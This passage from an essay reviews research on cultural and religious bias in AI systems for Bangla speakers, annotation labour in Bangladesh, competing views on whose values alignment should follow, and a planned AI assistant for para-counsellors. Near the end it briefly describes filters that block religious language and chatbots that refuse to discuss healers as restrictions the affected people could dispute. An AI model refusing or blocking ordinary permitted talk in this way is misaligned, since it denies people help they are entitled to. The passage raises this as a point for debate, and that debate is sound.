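They also measured which way each religious or national identity moved the replies. Only the Muslim persona moved them significantly closer to one side, the left (p = 0.0072). A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such tests. For the other three identities, p was above 0.7.

The tendency is probably real, but it is hard to say how much it matters. "Left" and "right" here mean GPT-4o's own imitations of left-wing and right-wing Bengalis. The results are mostly p-values, and with more than 2,000 posts, even a lean that a Bengali reader might not notice can be statistically significant.

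*BanglaBBQ* (2026) applies a different test to four newer models: GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen3 models. It measures how often they choose a stereotyped answer when the text doesn't contain enough information to answer. GPT-4.1-mini was the most biased, scoring 0.475 in English and 0.399 in Bangla, where zero means no bias. Three of the four models were less biased in Bangla than in English, so Bangla speakers don't always get the worse version. However, GPT-4.1-mini became more biased in Bangla than in English when the researchers reworded the prompt. The categories include education, regional origin and mental health, but not religion. All four models date from 2025, so neither study shows how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

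### Training material or place

One response to these problems is to build models in the regions that will use them. Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, tested this idea with questions about the Middle East. Shahid scored 280 conversations from 0 to 3 on seven signs of what the literary scholar Edward Said called Orientalism, such as describing people in the region as passive or treating Western concepts as neutral. GPT-4 averaged 1.73. Falcon3-7B-Instruct, built in Abu Dhabi and trained partly on Arabic, did worse, averaging 2.18. Shahid infers that a model's training data matters more than where it is built.

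Shahid acknowledges that the two models also differ greatly in size, which affects this kind of work. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) tested 28 models on 200 Bangla news articles and found that larger models were better at detecting political stance, so Falcon might have done worse only because it is small. Shahid also did not vary the training material, and another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the scoring without a formal check against independent human coders. The result counts against the assumption that a regional model will automatically be less biased, but it is weak evidence about why Falcon did worse.

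Shahid cites earlier work which found that six Indian language models matched Indian values no better than Western models did, whereas China's ERNIE Bot reflected Chinese norms. Shahid suggests that where a model is built matters only when its training data is largely cut off from Western material. Better data may not be enough, though. Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) found in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that GPT-4 over-represented dominant castes and religions in India, probably even more than its training data did. If so, training amplifies imbalances in the data as well as copying them.

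### Colonial history as a cause

These studies give good reason to think that labels and language coverage affect how AI systems treat people, but none tests whether colonial history explains why the labels and coverage are poor.

Bangla makes the colonial explanation worth taking seriously. Das, Ahmed and Guha put the number of speakers at more than 284 million, yet researchers class it as a "low-resource" language, one with little data and few tools. The reason can't be a shortage of speakers, but it may be poverty and the use of English in universities and business, and British rule plausibly contributed to both. One way to test this would be to compare Bangla with a language such as Thai, since Europeans never formally colonised Thailand. If models did equally badly in both languages after allowing for income and the amount of text online, colonial rule would look less important.

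A study that Ahmed did not co-author provides some evidence against the idea that models simply inherit historical social rankings. In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) describe how the printing press made the western dialect of upper-caste Hindu landlords the standard in Bengal. People came to associate the eastern dialect with Muslims and lower castes. Models that had inherited this ranking would be expected to favour Hindus and Indians.

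The researchers trained 38 models to classify Bengali text as positive or negative, using 19 datasets and two base models. The results were mostly in the opposite direction, with 61% of the models favouring Muslim identities and 24% Hindu ones, while 50% favoured Bangladeshis and 26% Indians. Models based on BanglaBERT were generally less biased than those based on a multilingual model, which again suggests that language coverage matters.

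The researchers found no significant link between the dataset developers' backgrounds and bias. They could easily have missed one, because they had only 19 datasets and most of the developers were Muslim, male and Bangladeshi.

The GPT-4o audit also can't distinguish between two explanations that Das, Ahmed and Guha suggest for its result. The model may have carried over a Western pattern in which the left defends Muslims as a minority, although Muslims are the majority among Bengalis. Or left-wing and Muslim writing may really overlap, for instance in postcolonial scholarship from Muslim-majority countries. Only the first explanation involves imposing Western assumptions.

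### Labelling as a job

In his "Ethics in Translation" seminar, also in November 2025, Ahmed said that people in much of the Global South encounter AI as repairers and annotators as well as users, citing informal data repair in Dhaka as one example. According to KMDI, he also discussed the growing annotation industries of Bangladesh, India and China. Promoters of these industries present labelling as a path to development, while Ahmed worries about exploitation, recognition and whether the work will last.

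Other researchers have documented the first two problems. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), by the German development agency GIZ, describes data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa on very short contracts, often without written terms and outside the protection of labour law because of subcontracting. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Sambasivan and Prabhat interviewed 25 annotators in India, along with industry experts and AI practitioners, and found that the priorities of people higher up dictated the annotators' work.

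The workers' own view is more mixed. For *‘Ghostcrafting AI’*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months studying online platform workers in Bangladesh, some of whom rented computers in cyber-cafés to do the job. The workers saw the work as a route to prestige and a better life, even though they received no credit in the finished AI systems.

This supports the main reply to critics of the industry. In Times Higher Education's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026), the bioethicist Jantina de Vries says that people discuss data work in Kenya too simply. De Vries thinks workers need protection, psychological support and stable employment, but that the jobs also bring income where there are few alternatives. In The Daily Star's *Can data annotation for AI solve the unemployment crisis?*, a Bangladeshi academic goes further and argues that annotation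 could become a major export, as garments did. The garment industry gave millions of Bangladeshis work, but in 2013 the collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building killed more than 1,100 people.

De Vries's and Ahmed's views are mostly compatible. A job can be better than the alternatives and still be underpaid, and banning it would hurt the people doing it. The practical dispute is about contracts and pay, and who bears the cost of improving them.

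Ahmed's argument also depends on bad working conditions changing the labels. Munir and colleagues report that workers who fear losing pay suppress their own judgment and guess what the client wants. That is plausible, and it would make the invented comment's label depend partly on what a worker imagines an American manager thinks. But the Vio-Lens annotators were paid, had 10 to 12 days for the work and got an extension when they had exams, and they still had no category for faith and no clear guidance on religious language. Better conditions would help workers and might make their answers more honest, but they would not fix a bad set of categories.

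It is harder to judge whether the work will last. Munir and colleagues describe a shift towards AI models producing the labels and humans checking them, and warn that checkers tend to accept any plausible suggestion. The models may not deserve that trust. In a 2026 study that Ahmed co-wrote, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues asked three Llama models and a small Ministral model to explain why texts were toxic. The explanations sounded sensible but became inconsistent when the researchers asked how the reasons fitted together, though stronger models may do better. If a model labelled the invented comment first, an annotator would see "justification of violence" already filled in, and would have to overrule that label to record that the comment might be a prayer.

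## Whose values AI should follow, and who should decide

The students who labelled Bangla comments had to choose their categories before anyone could disagree about a label. Developers of an AI system that gives advice make a similar choice when they decide what good advice is. Most alignment researchers and their critics hold one of four views about how developers should choose and who should be able to overrule them.

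### Four answers

Defenders of shared principles want one set of rules for every country, usually grounded in human rights. Governments would negotiate the rules, as they did with the UNESCO Recommendation and the New Delhi declaration of 2026, and each country would work out the details. Arun's Indian case showed why people may need such rules to protect them from their own government.

Tan Zhi Xuan, who studies how computers can infer people's motives, wants AI to draw on many moral traditions. Xuan thinks alignment research has relied on a narrow part of philosophy, which sees people as seekers of reward and ethics as a matter of outcomes. Other traditions may contain ideas that researchers need and haven't read. Relying on one moral theory is also risky because nobody knows which is right, and peoples who disagree are unlikely to accept a system built on someone else's philosophy. Xuan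 is most persuaded by the need to respect people's freedom to choose their own ideals.

One of Xuan's examples comes from Confucian ethics. Game theorists tend to explain manners as a way for people to coordinate. On one reading of Confucius, ritual matters in itself, because people without shared forms of courtesy could not express respect at all. An AI system built only on the game theorists' account might advise a family to skip an inconvenient funeral rite, without accounting for the respect the rite expresses.

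Xuan and co-authors made part of this case in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), where they object to the common assumption that people's preferences adequately represent their values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) illustrates the problem with a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The recommendation software records this wish as engagement, the company counts it as daily active users, and it reaches the market as quarterly revenue. Xuan's alternative, described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Beyond Preference Alignment*, is to give AI systems social roles and let social consensus guide them. An AI tutor, for instance, would follow the norms that people accept for tutors.

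Some alignment researchers reply that they don't need a theory of the good. They want a system that does a given task as the user meant it, and they would leave the choice of tasks to markets, law and public pressure. Xuan answers that understanding what people mean takes common sense, which includes social and moral sense. The developers of the village health chatbot, for example, could not tell it to "correct medical misinformation" without some view about healers.

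Ishtiaque Ahmed proposes building a system with and for a particular community, whose members help decide its purpose. Xuan's pluralism could produce a single model trained on many traditions. Such a model might describe Buddhist ethics in detail and still misinterpret what a worried farmer in Faridpur tells it.

A fourth group doubts that "aligning AI with human values" is a sound aim. One example is *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). This Ahmed is Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, not Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed, and her co-authors include Abeba Birhane, Jackie Kay and Kris Shrishak. They started from four much-cited papers, found 576 that cited them, and read 94 of those closely. Of the 94, 79% did not define or describe values, 91% did not specify whose values were meant, and 82% treated preferences as a substitute for values.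 The researchers also worry that AI models are replacing human judges in training and testing, which would leave people fewer ways to contest the result.

The four original papers all concern training models on human preferences or feedback, which partly explains why the papers citing them also rely on preferences. Smart and colleagues report that their readers agreed around 85% of the time overall, but the figures they give for fifteen questions average about 70%. The readers agreed on whether a paper defined value at all only three-quarters of the time. The finding that most papers leave values undefined probably still holds, but these disagreements make the exact percentages less reliable.

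A field can also make progress towards a badly defined aim, as medicine did with health. In an earlier abstract of the same paper, Shazeda Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues make the better argument that nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose model, so it can never reach a "fully aligned end state". This counts against certifying a model as aligned, though not against improving it. Certification already matters commercially. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives because the company claimed they were value-aligned, and nobody had independently evaluated the claim. The researchers also recommend theories of value from psychology and anthropology, so they are asking the field to rethink its aim rather than give up.

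### An assistant for counsellors

Ishtiaque Ahmed can now test his own answer with a $1.8 million grant from the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed leads project pioneering culturally grounded AI for mental health* announced the grant in October 2026. Over two years, his group will build an AI assistant for para-counsellors, front-line workers who are often the only source of mental health support in poor parts of Bangladesh. The country has roughly one therapist for every 85,000 people. The Bangladeshi partners are SAJIDA Foundation, a non-profit, and mPower, a social enterprise.

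The counsellor will use the assistant to prepare for sessions, interpret what a client has told her and plan what to do next. The AI never communicates with the client, and the counsellor reviews every suggestion and can edit or discard it.

The announcement explains the need for it with the Bangla phrase *manoshik chap*, literally "mental pressure", which it translates as "tension". The phrase can have economic, social and spiritual meanings. For example, a client might tell a counsellor that she has *manoshik chap* and cannot sleep. She owes money to a lender, her in-laws blame her for the debt, and she feels guilty about neglecting her prayers. A model that translates the phrase as "anxiety" might suggest breathing exercises and a regular bedtime. She may have clinical anxiety, and the exercises may help, but the counsellor would miss the debt, the quarrel and the guilt, which are what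 she wanted to talk about.

The technical plan is to combine a language model with a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts and causes. Before the model writes anything, the software retrieves the parts of the network relevant to the counsellor's notes. In the imagined case, it might retrieve links from debt to family conflict and from both to sleeplessness, and suggest asking which came first.

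Wellcome's *Culturally Aligned Generative AI to Support Para-Counselors in Low-Resource Community Mental Health* lists among the reasons for the project that para-counsellors make "oversimplified or incorrect attributions", such as blaming all distress on money. The tool is meant to fit both the client's experience and scientific understanding, rather than simply defer to local opinion. This is more moderate than Ahmed's position in his 2021 talk, where he complained of AI imposing scientific rationality. The project is also less Toronto-based than the announcement suggests, since five of the six grantholders work in Bangladesh.

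The project has no trial results yet. According to mPower's *Culturally Aligned Generative AI to Support Para-Counselors in Low-Resource Mental Health Settings*, a feasibility pilot using anonymised data from 402 clients found risks of bias in the raw records, so the team changed the design. The main study will involve 15 para-counsellors and about 450 clients at ten sites, with four to six session narratives per client (1,800 to 2,700 in total). About 100 people with experience of mental illness and 20 clinicians and cultural experts will also take part.

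Ahmed says that cultural alignment is "the whole problem we are trying to solve" and should not be "a finishing touch". A fair test of this view would give some counsellors his assistant and others a leading general-purpose model briefly instructed to ask about money, family and faith. If clients in the first group recovered better, that would be good evidence for his view. If the two groups did equally well, a short instruction would have achieved what he says requires a whole design. The worst result for him would be if his assistant harmed clients, for example by explaining a client's psychosis as a family quarrel and delaying her treatment.

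mPower's description covers usability, safety, cultural relevance and the counsellors' skills, but does not mention a comparison group. Counsellors could find the tool usable and culturally apt without their clients getting any better. Even with a comparison the study would be fairly small, because clients who share a counsellor tend to have similar outcomes. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of clients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of clients per counsellor and ρ measures how similar they are. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.05, 450 clients carry about as much information as 184 unrelated ones. That would be enough to detect a fairly large benefit, but the study could easily miss a small one.

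The counsellor's review may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. People who check AI suggestions tend to accept plausible ones, a problem Munir and colleagues warned about in annotation, and these counsellors have limited training. The researchers could test the safeguard by recording how often counsellors change a suggestion and whether they catch planted mistakes.

Two projects in India will provide some comparison. Wellcome's *Bridging the Treatment Gap with AI-Enhanced Supervision (BRIDGE-AI)* describes a tool that gives feedback to non-specialist counsellors, drawing on more than 4,000 therapy sessions in Hindi. Imperial College London's *Wysa and Imperial to test AI mental health tool for girls* describes a plan to adapt an existing digital treatment for rural India. This is close to the approach Ahmed rejects, so his case would be weaker if the adapted treatment works well there,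 although teenage girls in India and para-counsellors in Bangladesh are very different users.

### Artists who might bargain together

Ahmed has also worked on community design for AI image generators. *Collective Agency in Art-making* (Safir, Tahsin and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that the usual protections for artists assume an individual creator who owns a work and claims payment for it. But rickshaw painters and people who draw *alpana*, the patterns Bengalis make for rituals and festivals, work with motifs that no single artist invented.

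Over nine months in 2024, the researchers held three workshops with 26 art and architecture students, architects and designers, and two group discussions with five rickshaw painters. They also interviewed *alpana* and henna artists individually. In the workshops they used short invented stories, including one about a young Bangladeshi artist who learns that an image-sharing site is training AI on her work without her consent. The researchers conclude that the artists have a "collective agency" rooted in shared culture, joint work and recognition. They propose that communities control their own data and bargain collectively with AI companies.

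The proposal fits the art forms well, but it is less of an alternative to Western ethics than the paper implies. European and American trade unions have long bargained collectively. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Tanase, You and Morrison, 2026) describes work with three disability organisations across the Global North and South on a tool that helps communities define good representation. Morrison also co-wrote the Bangladeshi study. Apparently groups in rich countries want a collective say too, so the dispute is at least partly between individuals and groups, wherever they live.

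### Foreign values or too little access

Many development economists would say Bangladesh's main difficulty is digital access and skills rather than the values built into AI. Parray (2026), UNDP's economic adviser in the country, argues in *Will artificial intelligence widen inequality?* that narrowing the digital gap is a good starting point for policy, and reports that 38% of women and 52% of men use mobile internet. The World Bank has a similar concern about skills and infrastructure, according to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh’s low AI readiness puts young workforce at risk*. If most women can't get online, a chatbot's values look like a secondary problem.

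The government's own AI readiness assessment gives this view some support. The ICT Division, the state's digital programme a2i, UNESCO and UNDP launched it in November 2025 (BSS, *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled*, 2025). It follows UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a standard questionnaire on a country's laws, society, education and infrastructure. Its main findings are that online government services and public trust in digital platforms are strong, while connectivity, computing capacity and data protection need work (MEA Tech Watch, *Bangladesh launches national roadmap for ethical, inclusive and rights-based AI development*).

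Ahmed's own research partly supports this view. *Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (Sultana, Samad and colleagues, 2026), on which Ahmed is last author, draws on a review of 35 university programmes and interviews with 25 students, nine teachers and 25 people in industry. Students said they had derived the equations for neural networks by hand but never trained one, because their universities lacked suitable processors. Teachers had little training in recent methods, and new course content could take years to be approved. None of the five leading programmes examined in detail had a dedicated course on AI ethics.

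The title also mentions the government's perspective, but the researchers interviewed no officials. They report 59 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each, which would total at least 44 hours, but about six hours of recordings. They also compare Bangladeshi courses with leading foreign programmes and a UNESCO framework, then criticise the country's dependence on Euro-American benchmarks. The shortage of processors is real by any benchmark. It is harder to say what a good Bangladeshi AI course would contain without foreign ones as a model, and the researchers make only general suggestions, such as local data and applications.

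In one story from the interviews, a junior developer who had recently graduated from university built an essay-scoring model for a government project, using real student data without consent. The model disadvantaged rural students and leaked personal information, and the company lost a major contract. The manager who told the story blamed neglect of fairness and consent. The story doesn't fit neatly into either side's account, because more processors would not have prevented these problems and foreign values don't seem to have caused them.

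International rankings don't settle the matter. Sultana and colleagues cite a 2023 index that ranks Bangladesh 82nd, with government vision as a strength and technology as a weakness. The Network Readiness Index's *Bangladesh* (2025) also ranks it 82nd, but lists technology as its main strength and governance as the area most in need of improvement. The indexes measure different things, so a minister could cite either.

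The capacity-first view seems right about priorities for people who have no access at all. It is less helpful once a system reaches them, and AI can reach people who never go online. For example, the mental health assistant can reach a client who has no phone if her counsellor has one, and it could harm her by misreading her distress.

### Principles for highly advanced models

A short paper from 2024 suggests that Ahmed is not simply an opponent of universal principles. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Principles and Guidelines for the Governance and Utilization*, Hossain and Ahmed (2024) discuss language models that surpass human intelligence. They expected such models to prove new mathematical results, for example, which AI systems have since begun to do. They draw their principles from the Australian government, UNESCO, the European Union and work on African views of AI, and write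 that the goal behind different regions' principles is "more or less the same".

Their proposals are strict:

- Developers share responsibility for harmful outcomes, even when a user misused the model.
- Users need a licence, and developers register their models with the government.
- Models go through a screening process like the one for new medicines before release.
- Developers prepare a fallback plan so that people can recover from a failure or at least contain it.

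Hossain and Ahmed justify controls such as licensing and screening by the scale of possible harm. They mention biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and compare advanced models with thermonuclear bombs. They accept that the controls would slow useful work, but give little evidence that they would prevent such harms. They describe the paper as a way of starting the discussion.

Hossain and Ahmed don't limit common rules to catastrophic risks. They also adopt UNESCO's guideline that AI for health and mental health should be "scientifically and medically proven". Applied to the counselling assistant, that standard would exclude a healer's explanation of illness unless scientists had tested it, or at least require the developers to say which parts of their causal network rest on science. A licence for knowledgeable users would also shut out most of the villagers whose participation Ahmed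 wants elsewhere. He could hold both positions by keeping common rules for catastrophic risks and letting communities settle everyday questions about illness, faith and family, which would resemble Arun's universal threshold with local design above it.

Joint authorship may partly explain the tension, since Hossain is the first author and the paper is unlike most of Ahmed's work. But the paper is also Ahmed's clearest involvement with the safety of advanced AI, and in it he and Hossain look for principles that apply everywhere.

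### Who speaks for a divided community

Someone has to decide which causes of distress go into the assistant's network. The imagined client blames her in-laws, who might blame her disobedience, while her husband blames the moneylender. All of them are local, so the developers can't use "Bangladeshi values" to decide whom to believe. People differ even more across the country. For UNDP's *AI and Human Development* (2026), researchers held interviews and group discussions across Bangladesh and found that young people, digital creators and marginalised communities experience AI differently.

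The Wellcome project partly answers this by paying people who have lived with mental illness to help design and evaluate the tool. This gives them more influence than their in-laws. The choice is morally defensible, but the researchers and their funder made it, and some families would object. The client also has less control than her counsellor, who can edit or discard what the AI suggests about her. Letting her hear and correct the AI's interpretation would be a simple improvement, provided she could do so in private.

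Xuan's appeal to social consensus has a similar weakness, since a consensus may reflect only the views of those who can safely speak. Collective bargaining for artists at least suggests a procedure, such as a vote, but a vote would bind even a painter who wants to sell his work to an AI company. Groups could instead decide about what they share, such as traditional motifs, while individuals decide about their own work and suffering. This rule would settle many cases, though probably not a family quarrel, where each person's suffering involves the others.

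### When local values conflict with safety rules

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, observes that research on pluralist alignment pays little attention to safety. Pluralism and safety can conflict. Suppose a client hears voices, her family thinks a spirit is responsible, and the assistant's rules require referral to a doctor for suspected psychosis. Villagers in Ahmed's fieldwork already combine clinics with healers, which suggests that the counsellor could arrange the referral without ridiculing the family's explanation.

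In a harder case, a client says she intends to kill herself and begs the counsellor to tell nobody, because the shame would ruin her family. The counsellor can't both keep the secret and get urgent help from others. Most people would probably put her life first, including many who take family honour seriously. Local knowledge still matters for deciding whom to call, since the family may be part of the danger.

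Local consent carries even less weight when outsiders bear the risk. A community could not reasonably permit itself to use AI to make a dangerous virus, because the virus would spread beyond the community. Hossain and Ahmed's common rules are most convincing in such cases. They are less convincing for a filter that treats religious language as a threat and blocks it, or a chatbot that refuses to discuss healers. Developers may describe both restrictions as safety measures, but the people affected could reasonably dispute that.

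A body modelled on a drug regulator, as Hossain and Ahmed suggest, could hear such disputes, but Sultana and colleagues report that Bangladesh has no national procedure for assessing the impact of algorithms. Until it has one, foreign companies and regulators will make many of these decisions, and few of them will understand Bengali terms such as *manoshik chap*.
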